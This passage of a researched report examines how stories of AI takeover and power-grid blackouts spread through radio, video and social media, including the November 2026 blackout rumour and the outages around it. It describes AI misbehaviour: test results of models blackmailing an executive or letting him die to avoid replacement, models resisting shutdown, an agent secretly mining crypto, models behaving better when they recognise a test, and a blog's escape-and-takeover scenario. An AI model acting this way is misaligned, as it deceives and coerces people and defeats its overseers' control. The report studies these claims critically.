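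The argument can be disputed, because people choose which AIs to build and buy, and they could select for obedience as well as performance, especially if laws required it. But nobody who read only the viral story could debate this, because the story included the researcher's name and his general worry but not the mechanism.

The story puts a real researcher's name beside an exact date, which makes fiction look like a forecast. If 9 June 2027 passes without incident, readers may conclude that Hendrycks was wrong about competition too. MGR Online treats the story more favorably, as a fictional scenario that helps ordinary readers picture a risk, and the writer may have intended that.

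### Do the tests themselves mislead?

Some critics find fault with the laboratory research itself, not just the retellings. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. But he objects to concluding from these tests that AIs will resist shutdown when resisting would lead to catastrophe. No model in the shutdown study was about to cause serious harm. It was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad thinks the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

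The blackmail test is open to a similar criticism, much of which Anthropic made first. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. An employee who learns they are going to be replaced can object, ask a colleague or do nothing. A test that removes most of these options will produce more blackmail than would occur in an office.

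Researchers who build such tests reply that they need contrived situations to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 sessions. A team that reads 1,000 ordinary sessions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million sessions daily. To find such behaviour before release, researchers construct situations in which it is likely. They also found dangerous behaviour in models from several companies, which makes it hard to dismiss as one developer's mistake.

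This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify applying their percentages to real use. How often blackmail would occur there depends on how often such a situation arises and how often a model resorts to blackmail when it does. The 96 per cent figure is an estimate of how often a model resorts to blackmail in one invented situation. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise, and Anthropic considered the lethal scenario even less likely to arise than the blackmail one. The incidents of 2026 affected real computers and have to be judged separately.

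A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, "The point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers," with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This doesn't make the results false, but researchers who choose an affair and a five o'clock deadline for their effect on an audience should expect people to repeat the plot more than the caveats, and they share some responsibility when that happens.

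### Six questions for a retelling

On 11 February 2026, the X user Dom Lucre announced that a policy chief at Anthropic had "just revealed" that Claude was "willing to blackmail and kill in order to avoid being shut down". NDTV (2026) reported that the post included a clip of Daisy McGregor, the company's UK policy chief, at a conference in Sydney. A reader can recover most of what the post left out by asking six questions.

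1. *Did this happen to real people or computers, in a test, or only in someone's imagination?* It happened in a test, as the post did mention. The post didn't mention that the victim was fictional.

2. *Who did the original work, and when?* Anthropic published it in June 2025, and McGregor spoke later that year. Nobody had "just revealed" anything in February 2026.

3. *What could the system do, and what choices did it have?* William Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, mocked the claim by asking how a computer model could kill anybody, perhaps by flashing the screen. In the test it could cancel an emergency alert. His question was a good one, but he treated it as a refutation and didn't look for the answer. He also thought that programmers could stop blackmail by inserting some code. In one of Anthropic's attempts, training on examples very close to the test only reduced bad behaviour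 from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding reasons to the examples brought it down to 3.

4. *How often did it happen, and in how many systems?* Most of the models that Anthropic tested let the executive die in the harshest version, so the result was never peculiar to Claude. The 96 per cent that often accompanies the story is the rate for blackmail.

5. *What happened with newer models or different instructions?* Newer Claude models stopped attempting blackmail in this test, though they may have recognised it. The Hans India's *Claude AI's Shutdown Simulation Sparks Fresh Concerns Over AI Safety* placed the old results next to findings about the newer Claude 4.6, but those concerned help with crimes and chemical weapons, which is a matter of misuse.

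6. *Which parts of the story are missing from the original?* The phrase "ready to kill someone" came from the host of the event. McGregor answered yes and called it a massive concern. The post also states the motive as a fact, although the researchers were unsure of it. It adds no power station and no date, which makes it a good deal more accurate than the story about 9 June 2027.

The claim still fits in a social media post when the missing details are restored: in a 2025 experiment with an invented company, most of the AI models tested cancelled a rescue alert for a fictional executive who planned to replace them.

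## How radio, video and social media carry the stories

Most people hear stories of AI takeover and grid sabotage from someone they already listen to or follow, and rarely from the researcher or engineer whose work the story is based on. That person may have a programme to fill, a film to promote or a subscription to sell. These incentives affect which claims people hear and whether they hear the correction, though they don't make a claim false.

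### A forecast on talk radio

Americans aged 13 and over spend about a quarter of their audio listening time on speech, according to Edison Research's *Podcasts Lead AM/FM in Spoken-Word Listening, Marking a First* (2026). AM and FM radio had 75 per cent of that speech listening in 2015. In 2025 podcasts led for the first time, with 40 per cent to talk radio's 39. Radio still reaches more people with news, though. According to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults get news from radio at least sometimes, compared with 32 per cent from podcasts.

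Audience figures for individual hosts are much less reliable, because ratings companies measure local markets and don't publish national totals for them. The conservative host Glenn Beck, who later told his listeners about the o3 shutdown test, is on more than 400 stations, but that only shows how many people could hear him rather than how many do. The streaming platform Talk Stream Live ranked him fifth among talk shows in 2025 and put the overnight programme *Coast to Coast AM* in its top ten, according to Radio Online's *TSL Power 50 Ranks Top Streaming Talk Shows of 2025*. The ranking covers only listening through that platform.

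In April 2014 Beck predicted that if the weather was the same the following year, "the east coast will have no power. It will be in total blackout." His website published his remarks as *Just how big a threat does the U.S. power grid face?* An unnamed friend in the energy business had told him that the East had been one power plant away from a blackout all winter. Beck blamed the Environmental Protection Agency for forcing coal plants to close. He said that 75 per cent of the power stations due to shut on 1 January 2015 had been running at full capacity.

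The worry behind the forecast was reasonable. During the extreme cold of January 2014, about a fifth of the generating capacity of PJM, the largest grid operator in the East, was out of action. American Electric Power, a big utility, said it had needed 89 per cent of the capacity it planned to retire. But a shortage of power plants normally leads to rolling blackouts, in which operators disconnect one district after another for an hour or so, and not to a whole coast losing power. Beck seems to have known this, because later in the same broadcast he made a much milder forecast of "at least – rolling blackouts all over the east".

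Neither version came true. February 2015 was again bitterly cold, and demand in PJM's area reached a winter record of more than 143,000 megawatts, but the grid kept working. That July, the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* gave two recent examples of major regional outages, the Northeast blackout of 2003 and Superstorm Sandy in 2012. But many of the coal plants didn't close until the spring of 2015, after the worst of the cold, so the winter was not a perfect test of Beck's argument.

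The broadcast also advertised Beck's media company, TheBlaze. Beck told listeners that one of its reporters would reveal more that evening on his television programme, and the web version offered non-subscribers a 14-day free trial. A listener who signed up because of the forecast had paid long before anyone could check it. No blackout had happened by the following April, but that was not news, and Beck had produced some 250 more programmes by then.

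### The guest with a film to promote

*Coast to Coast AM* has been on the air since 1988 and deals mostly with the paranormal and conspiracy theories. On 7 January 2026 the host, George Noory, interviewed David Tice, the producer of the power-grid documentary *Grid Down, Power Up*. In the second half of the programme, another guest described a red-eyed winged humanoid in Chicago. According to the programme's summary, *Protecting the Grid / Winged Humanoids & Cryptids*, Tice said that the United States has about 70,000 substations and that losing as few as 15 to 20 important ones could black out the country for more than a year. He added that as many as 90 per cent of Americans would die in a long blackout, a figure that goes back to the plot of the novel *One Second After*.

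The substation claim resembles a real government study, though a listener had no easy way to tell. In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told his staff to identify the most critical substations in each of the country's three main grids. They used power-flow software, which calculates how electricity redistributes over the remaining lines when a substation fails. In March 2014 Rebecca Smith reported in the Wall Street Journal that, according to the study, the whole country could lose power for weeks or months if saboteurs disabled nine substations on a very hot summer day, four in the East, three in the West and two in Texas.

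Smith also quoted a much longer estimate from an internal memo by Leonard Tao, director of external affairs at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Tao wrote that the grid would be down for "at least 18 months, probably longer" if attackers destroyed nine substations and a transformer manufacturer. He told Smith that his job was to help Wellinghoff simplify the analysis. Senator Lisa Murkowski asked why the memo's tone and substance were "significantly more dramatic" than those of the study, and the commission later described the memo to the Senate as an internal email.

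Department of Energy officials criticized the study when they were considering whether to classify it as secret. *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), by the department's Office of Inspector General, quotes their conclusions. The officials objected that the study assumed peak output at the targeted power stations, the failure of every safety system and no way to restore the substations. Even on these "highly unlikely assumptions", they wrote, the result would be "islands of power", meaning parts of the grid that separate from the rest and keep running on their own plants.

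This criticism is also inconclusive. The officials were deciding whether to keep the study secret, and several government experts were reluctant to classify it because they wanted to keep sharing it with utilities. Some experts told Smith that other widely used simulations gave similar results. The Congressional Research Service reviewed both sides and called the risk "an open question". It noted that most analysts thought severe regional blackouts, and perhaps a national one, were technically possible. No American region had ever lost several of these large transformers at once. In April 2013 gunmen shot 17 of them at one California substation, and the grid operator still avoided a blackout.

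Tice's number of substations is therefore more cautious than the commission's nine. The length of his blackout is harder to defend, because he assumes customers would have no power until the transformers were replaced. In 2010, transformers usually took 5 to 16 months to deliver, and sometimes more than 20. In the meantime, operators could reroute power, bring in portable transformers and ration the remaining supply. People might have electricity for only part of each day for months, which would be a disaster, but not a continuous blackout.

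Tice proposed spending $4 billion on devices to protect about 6,000 transformers. The devices could help against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses by blocking the currents these send through the ground. They would not protect against rifle attacks or hackers opening breakers, which are more likely to take out 15 chosen substations.

A guest like Tice costs a programme little and arrives with a prepared story, and he reaches people who may watch his film. The show's summary lists nobody from a utility or the regulator who could have replied in the same hour. The regulator also couldn't easily explain which parts of a retelling were wrong, because it treated the study as sensitive and wouldn't discuss it. When Smith's article appeared, the commission's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, attacked the newspaper for publishing it, according to Courthouse News Service's *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting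 Blackout Risk*.

Coast to Coast AM does not always predict disaster. In its *Future of Artificial Intelligence / Divine Miracles*, former CIA officer Adam Hardage warned of AI agents that make decisions without people, but he also praised AI as a writing assistant and expected more work for electricians and plumbers. On 12 December 2025, callers to the programme's open phone lines discussed whether AI would help civilisation or bring it down. Open lines let people voice worries that many experts never hear, but they also broadcast claims that nobody has had time to check.

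### Preparedness media

SurvivalBlog advises people on how to survive the collapse of society. Its founder, James Wesley, Rawles (he writes his name with the comma), published *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* there in 2026. He feared that "perhaps within months" an AI would escape from its developers and copy itself around the world. In his twelve-day worst case, the AI controls nearly all surveillance systems by the third day and has bribed or blackmailed political leaders by the fifth. On the ninth day it attacks the infrastructure of countries that resist, mainly through the operational technology that controls it. On the twelfth it declares world peace and launches a global digital currency.

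Rawles admits his timescale may be wrong by a factor of ten, so it could be anywhere from about a day to four months. In the next sentence he says the process could take years or just minutes. A forecast this loose can't guide a decision that depends on timing, such as when to sell a house. Yet he tells readers the spring and summer of 2026 may be their last chance to move to a thinly populated farming region.

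In another, apparently older post on SurvivalBlog, Rawles expected the first self-aware AI only by 2032. He gave the same advice there, telling readers to relocate if necessary, plant a large vegetable garden and learn to live off the grid. Since his advice stayed the same when he moved the predicted danger several years closer, he may have used the forecast mainly as an occasion to repeat it. The older post also proposes deliberately shutting down power grids and the internet, which Rawles admits could cause an economic depression lasting five or six decades. One version of the November 2026 rumour has the same plot, though nothing shows that it came from him. He allowed anyone to republish the full text of the post with a link back, which made it easy to copy.

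Several of his terms go beyond the evidence. He writes of AI "showing signs of self-awareness", which in SurvivalBlog's *AI* describes models that behave well when they know someone is testing them. A model can recognise a test from clues in the text, such as an implausibly convenient email, much as a spam filter recognises a fraud. This is a problem for researchers, but it isn't evidence of an inner life. The "self-preservation" he mentions fits the results of the shutdown and blackmail tests, though the researchers who ran them were unsure of the motive. His remark about AIs secretly mining cryptocurrency is better supported. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had caught an agent attempting it during training.

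The sources Rawles recommends most strongly don't support moving to a farm. He asks readers to spend two hours on an interview with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript, summarises Harris's case as an argument for better governing a technology that companies are racing to build. Rawles also recommends Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title implies that a self-sufficient house wouldn't save anyone once the technology was built. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

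Harris is a guest on many programmes, and their audiences get different advice. Eight days after that interview came out, he appeared on Sam Harris's podcast to discuss the documentary *The AI Doc* and cooperation between the United States and China, according to the episode notes for *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026). After an earlier interview with him, Beck's website listed five things to demand from members of Congress, including protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for AI companies. Beck's listeners could act on that list without believing in an AI takeover. Rawles turned a similar warning into advice for a single household.

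SurvivalBlog earns money from worried readers. In his warning, Rawles promotes a book on choosing a retreat, which he wrote with his son, and a printed newsletter that costs $50 for three years. On another page, advertisements for survival belts, camping stoves and water filters accompany a quotation about AI insiders who own houses to flee to. Rawles has no financial reason to tell readers that they can wait, though he may well believe everything he writes, and some of what he recommends, such as stored food and water, is useful in any blackout.

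He also predicts that if an AI does take over, the established media will all repeat that there is no cause for alarm. A reader who believes this prediction will take a reassuring news report as a sign that the takeover has begun, and so will distrust the people best able to correct the story.

### Ranking, copying and AI-made clips

On most social platforms, software chooses what each person sees next. It predicts how likely the person is to like a post, reply to it, share it or keep watching, and combines these predictions into a score. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published some of the weights in its formula: 0.5 for a predicted like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

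Suppose the software predicts that 4 per cent of viewers will like an engineer's explanation of protective relays and 0.2 per cent will reply. The explanation scores 0.02 for likes and 0.027 for replies, or 0.047 in total. A second post, claiming that an AI will cut the power on Friday, gets likes from 2 per cent of viewers and replies from another 2 per cent, many calling it nonsense. It scores 0.01 plus 0.27, about six times as much, so people who reply to correct the claim help to spread it. The formula also took points away when users were likely to report a post or ask to see less of its author, so posts that caused outrage did not always score well. X has since rebuilt its system, and other platforms use other formulas. Video platforms give a lot of weight to how long people watch, which favours clips that give the answer only at the end.

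YouTube and X share some of their income with the people who post. YouTube pays them 55 per cent of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45 per cent from short ones. X pays according to how much its paying subscribers engage with a post. An account can therefore earn as much from people who disbelieve a story as from people who believe it.

Popular clips are easy to copy into other languages. Within minutes, software can translate a Spanish script, read it aloud in Romanian and generate new pictures of a dark city. The November 2026 rumour, which also drew on a doctored video of Donald Trump and on accounts promoting cryptocurrency, circulated in Spanish, Romanian, Greek and English. A correction usually stays in one language, so Red Uno's article was of little use to someone who had seen the claim in Greek. Each new copy also has its own address, so removing one leaves the others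 in place.

In 2025 Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos the site offered, or 21 per cent, as low-quality AI-generated material. The figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from one account and relies on Kapwing's own judgement. It also covers videos on all subjects, so it does not show how many were about AI takeover.

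### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of false news, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), covers about 126,000 chains of tweets from 2006 to 2017, each about a story that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from people. False stories were also more novel, which may be why people shared them more.

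The study covers only stories that fact-checkers had looked into, and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading. Its results don't mean that any false claim will spread further than any true one. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that false and true stories that reached the same number of people had spread in much the same pattern. On this reading, people were somewhat more likely to pass on each false story, but false stories didn't move through the network in a different way.

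In 2017, William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, counting words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate" and "shame". Each such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, mostly from people on the same political side. In 2021, Jason Burton and colleagues found the same pattern in some other sets of tweets but not all. They also showed that an absurd measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet, could seem to predict sharing in the same way. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled 27 studies and found a smaller effect of about 13 per cent. The effect is probably real on average, but it is too small to explain why a particular clip reaches 17 million people.

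In 2025 Smitha Milli and colleagues published a test of Twitter's ranking. About 800 users rated posts that the platform's software had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts that the software picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest political posts. Users reacted more to the political posts that the software picked but didn't prefer them. This is a weakness of any system that treats a reaction as a sign of approval.

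Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed a Community Note, a short correction that appears under a post once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. After a note appeared, reposts fell by nearly half. Over the whole life of a post, however, notes reduced reposts by only about 12 per cent, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared.

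These studies covered politics and ordinary rumours on one platform, not AI takeover on TikTok. They make it plausible that frightening, novel claims about AI spread more easily than other claims, but they didn't test this. A rumour that names a date may spread differently from other false news, since people have a reason to warn their friends before that day but not after it.

### An essay with tens of millions of views

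Long texts can also spread on social media, as happened with "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted on X in February 2026. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that other office workers would soon have the same experience. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people understood what the coronavirus would do. The essay is mainly about jobs and describes no plot against the power grid, so people who shared it as a takeover warning were using it to make a different claim.

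Within days the essay's view count had reached tens of millions, and the AI critic Gary Marcus put "nearly 50 million" in the title of his rebuttal. The number comes from X's own counter, which outsiders can't audit. X adds a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post and may count the same person several times, so someone who scrolls past the headline twice can add two views without reading the essay. The count is good evidence that the essay appeared on many screens, but it doesn't measure how many people finished its several thousand words or agreed with them.

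Marcus objected that Shumer offered no data for his claim that AI could now write complicated software without errors. Shumer had also cited measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and Marcus pointed out that these use a success rate of 50 per cent. People would still have to supervise a system that fails half the time. Shumer sells AI products, so he had a commercial interest in advising readers to start using AI seriously. But he was describing tools he used every day, and readers could try them for themselves, which they can't do with a secret plan to cut off the electricity.

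### Paid persuasion

Some of the warnings about AI on popular science channels are sponsored. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube channel SciShow called "We've Lost Control of AI". The sponsorship was public, and critics soon criticized it. In the video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, one of them, a software professional since the 1980s, accuses SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill of spreading the AI industry's propaganda and traces at least some of their message to ControlAI.

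The critic argues that technology executives would rather have people worry about extinction than about disinformation, lost jobs and violations of human rights, and that stories of a godlike machine also make the product look powerful. The critic complains that SciShow cited a statement on the risk of extinction but left out another that calls for international "red lines" on AI and was signed by several Nobel laureates who did not sign the first.

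The complaint about the omission is fair, but ControlAI is unlikely to be promoting the industry deliberately. It asks for legal limits on the most advanced systems and rejects the idea that their arrival is inevitable, which is one of the three beliefs the critic attacks. A campaign can still help companies unintentionally if viewers remember only how powerful the machines are. A sponsor may simply pick presenters who already agree with it, so showing that the money changed what the channels said would require the contracts, earlier drafts of the scripts, or at least a comparison with what the presenters said about AI before anyone paid them.

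Some funders also pay to spread the opposite message. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign that November. In 2026 Wired reported that the group was also paying influencers to praise American AI and to present Chinese AI as a threat. Its supporters say that the public hears too little about the benefits of AI and that the United States must not fall behind China.

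Under American consumer-protection rules, influencers should tell viewers when someone has paid them. A disclosure label can name the group that paid, but usually not that group's donors. The label also tends to disappear when other accounts repost a thirty-second clip, so a viewer in another country may mistake a sponsored warning or reassurance for a scientist's or neighbour's own opinion.

Neither side has published good evidence of what its spending achieved. Views and signatures show that people watched or clicked, but many of them may have agreed already. To test the effect properly, researchers would show the sponsored video to a random half of a group and an unrelated video to the other half, then ask both halves the same questions some weeks later.

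## The rumour of a global blackout on 17 November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people on TikTok, X and Facebook warned each other that electricity, the internet and banking would stop worldwide on Tuesday 17 November. Their predictions of how long the blackout would last ranged from three days to three months. The power stayed on that day. But in the five days before it, Microsoft's email service, the American air traffic control network and the largest bank in the United States all had serious faults, so someone who had dismissed the rumour in early November could understandably wonder about it by the 16th.

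### An alert test, a post on X and an escaped AI

On 16 September the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Federal Communications Commission announced a test of the national Emergency Alert System for 2:20 p.m. Eastern Time on 17 November. Radio and television stations would interrupt their programmes for about a minute to broadcast a message saying it was only a test. Neither agency mentioned power cuts. American law requires such a test at least once every three years, and the first nationwide test was in November 2011, according to International Business Times' *November 17 Blackout Panic Goes Global* (2026).

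Accounts differ on how the blackout rumour began. Politis' *Έρχεται πάλι το τέλος του κόσμου;* (2026), an article from Cyprus, summarises a fact-check by the broadcaster France 24, which thought the rumour grew out of misreadings of the alert test. Gândul's *De ce se vorbește despre un blackout pe 17 noiembrie*, a Romanian article, reports two Italian explanations. The newspaper Il Messaggero traced the rumour to a post on X, which some fact-checkers date to 31 October, and also cited the test and an episode of *The Simpsons*. The debunking site Bufale un tanto al chilo traced it to the fear that an AI would escape human control and force people to shut down the internet and the power grid.

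All three explanations may be partly right, because they explain different things. The test explains the date, the post may explain how the rumour began to spread in late October, and the fear of a runaway AI explains the plot of one version but not its date. A post that named 17 November before FEMA's announcement would be evidence against France 24's account.

### How the parts fitted together

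The rumour's figure of 72 hours came from advice on preparing for emergencies. On 3 November the European Commission presented a guide that recommends keeping at least three days of supplies at home in case of natural disasters, power cuts, cyberattacks or geopolitical crises. In the rumour, this became the length of the blackout. The Commission had already given the same advice in March 2025, so it can't have been reacting to something it expected in November 2026.

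In other versions the blackout lasted 90 days. People connected this number with a Pentagon programme on keeping military bases supplied with power for 90 days. Preparing for a long outage does not mean that the Pentagon is predicting one.

An episode of *The Simpsons* seemed to predict the blackout. Hindustan Times' *No, the world is not facing a global blackout on November 17* (2026) identifies it as "It's a Blunderful Life", which first aired on 19 November 2023. In it an older Lisa remembers a blackout in Springfield, and a page of her diary shows the date 17 November and a storm warning. The episode gives no year. Gândul adds that the blackout happens six days before Thanksgiving and concludes that the date doesn't match. It does match 2023, when Thanksgiving fell on 23 November. In 2026 Thanksgiving was on the 26th, which would put the blackout on the 20th. The show's writers were probably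 using the calendar for the week of the broadcast.

Once a date is fixed, people can easily find more matches. Bo Polny, who calls himself "God's Analyst of Time" on X, pointed out that 17 November would be Trump's 666th full day in office. His count is correct, but it reaches 666 only because it starts on the day after the inauguration.

Most of these parts were real, which made the rumour hard to check by looking up each one. Someone who looked up the alert test would find an official notice with the right date. The diary page and the Commission's guide also existed. Only the connections between the parts were false.

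### The versions with AI and the versions without

UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes a version of the rumour without AI, in which hackers empty bank accounts, destroy financial data and leave the world without internet for three months. In the message that Hindustan Times quoted, hackers are also to blame, and the "advanced AI system" only does the repairs. An AI probably could not repair computers around the world, because it would have to reach them through a network that nobody could use.

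Only the versions about an escaped AI system or AI-assisted attackers present AI as the danger. In *Digital apocalypse fears grip US as technology outages fuel conspiracy theories*, Mullick (2026) lists "AI-driven cyberattacks" among the claims circulating in the United States and reports finding no credible evidence for any of them.

Some people repeated several versions of the rumour at once. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, quotes a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes. The speaker wonders whether the cause will be an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or "an AI takeover", and then says that many people think someone has "purposefully scheduled" the event as a "reset of technology". This combines a takeover story with a staged-crisis claim, and the two don't fit together well, because people who could schedule an AI takeover would still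 be in control.

Nobody has reliably counted how many posts belonged to each version. The video about the escaped AI got 17 million views, so the AI version was popular, but it was not necessarily the main one.

### Microsoft, 12 November

The first big failure came on Thursday 12 November. Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and people reported problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some staff went back to paper records, and some hospitals cancelled operations.

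Microsoft traced the outage to a fix it had installed in July on its gateway servers, the machines that pass users' requests to the right service. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but it contained a bug that appeared only under heavy load. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the bug was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker ones.

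About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's automatic systems moved the traffic of Teams, its video-meeting program, to the gateway that also handled email. About 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for another reason. The extra load triggered the bug, and servers stopped responding. Their traffic then moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them, much as power lines overload when a neighbouring line fails. At worst, more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back.

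Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. The company sells AI tools to programmers, so it has a reason to clear them, and outsiders can't inspect its servers. Still, it admitted to a bug, inadequate testing and failed safeguards, which a company would not invent to protect its reputation.

### The grounded flights, 13 November

On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at airports across the United States. The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA did not attribute all of the cancellations to the stop. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, according to UA.News. All of them landed safely.

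The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December, quoted at length in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November. The fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault he didn't know about, so the router couldn't configure itself properly, and he "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line.

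The FAA said the flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

The companies still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer to change its software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, considers the two types compatible if properly integrated. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the other type, says its product did what the contractor had configured it to do. The Transportation Department's leaders also have an interest, since a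 failure of old equipment supports their request to Congress for $50 billion to replace it. An inspector general is now investigating, so the division of blame may change. But all sides agree that the flood started with a router, even though blaming AI would have suited all three companies.

The FAA had launched an AI tool called SMART nationwide on 10 November, three days before the flights stopped, so it was reasonable to ask on the Friday evening whether the tool was involved. SMART brings together data on weather, flight paths and staffing. The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* called the timing convenient, but also reported that senior officials denied any connection. Air Space Intelligence, which makes the tool, denied a connection on the day the flights stopped. Bedford's later account makes one unlikely, because the technician's first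 attempt had failed almost three weeks before the launch.

### The banks, 16 November

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank complained that they couldn't use online banking or that payments were late. JPMorgan attributed its trouble to a software bug affecting its on-premises hardware and found no evidence of a cyberattack. Bank of America and U.S. Bank said their systems were working normally. Some U.S. Bank customers had to wait for payments involving another bank on Zelle, a money-transfer service. A fault at one bank can therefore cause complaints from customers of other banks and be mistaken for an attack on all of them.

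United Airlines delayed departures the same day for about an hour and 40 minutes. According to *Apagón mundial*, an article by Acento in the Dominican Republic, the fault was in a tool that calculates an aircraft's weight before take-off. News of faults at Apple and on the National Security Agency's classified network came on the 17th. Apple blamed an internal update and the agency blamed routine maintenance.

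By 18 November, lists of the failures were going round on social media. International Business Times' *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* listed 13 services with reported faults since the 11th. Nine organisations had confirmed a fault, and none of them blamed hackers. The other four entries were based on user complaints to a tracking website. After two large failures in two days, people were watching for more, so a slow banking app that would normally annoy a few customers could end up on a list.

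Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at the same time, which might link the failures. If so, the failures had separate immediate causes, but the simultaneous work made each of them more likely. But this explanation fits the two best-documented cases only loosely. Microsoft's faulty fix dated from July, and the FAA was replacing a copper line that was due to go out of service.

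None of these failures was a power cut.

### What Mullin said about AI

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, connected the outages with AI while trying to reassure people. At the White House on the evening of 13 November he said, "We have seen zero evidence this is a cyber attack" (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*). Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". When a reporter asked whether AI could be responsible, Mullin corrected the term: "We call it SI around here, remember? SI" (De La Garza, *‘Are you serious?’ Trump official sparks fury with remark during national emergency*).

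The new term makes such remarks easy to misunderstand. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and nobody claims that such a system runs air traffic control. Mullin also applies "SI" to ordinary tools that help programmers write code.

Mullin went further on Sean Hannity's Fox News programme on Monday 16 November, the evening before the predicted blackout. He called the incidents unrelated and said with "98 percent certainty" that they were not a cyberattack. He then passed on a theory from "one guy that's very smart with tech", whom he didn't name but said wasn't Elon Musk. The man had blamed SI "because these programs aren't designed to work as fast as SI is". Mullin compared a program that writes code and "self-fixes itself" to "a change order on a house", where one alteration leads to others. He added: "That was a conversation I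 had today. That kind of makes sense to me."

Mullin was repeating a guess and made that fairly clear, but the headline of Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented it as the probable cause. The theory doesn't fit what investigators have found. Microsoft ruled out AI tools, and the FAA's trouble began with a man, a router and a faulty cable. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, which leaves open whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. The theory is still not absurd, because a change to one piece of software can break another that depends on it, and a tool that makes many changes quickly could cause more of these failures than a human programmer would.

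Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, replied on X that the cause might be AI, ordinary software bugs or old equipment, and asked for facts first. Nobody yet knew the cause that Monday, so his reply was the more accurate account.

PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) reported on the 17th that Mullin had also said Americans did not need to stockpile for widespread disruptions to power, water and food. On Fox he had said he expected more outages as companies and agencies brought in new technology. The two statements are compatible, because people don't need three months of food to get through a brief outage, such as a day without email. But a worried viewer may have remembered only the prediction of more outages.

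### Who gained from the rumour

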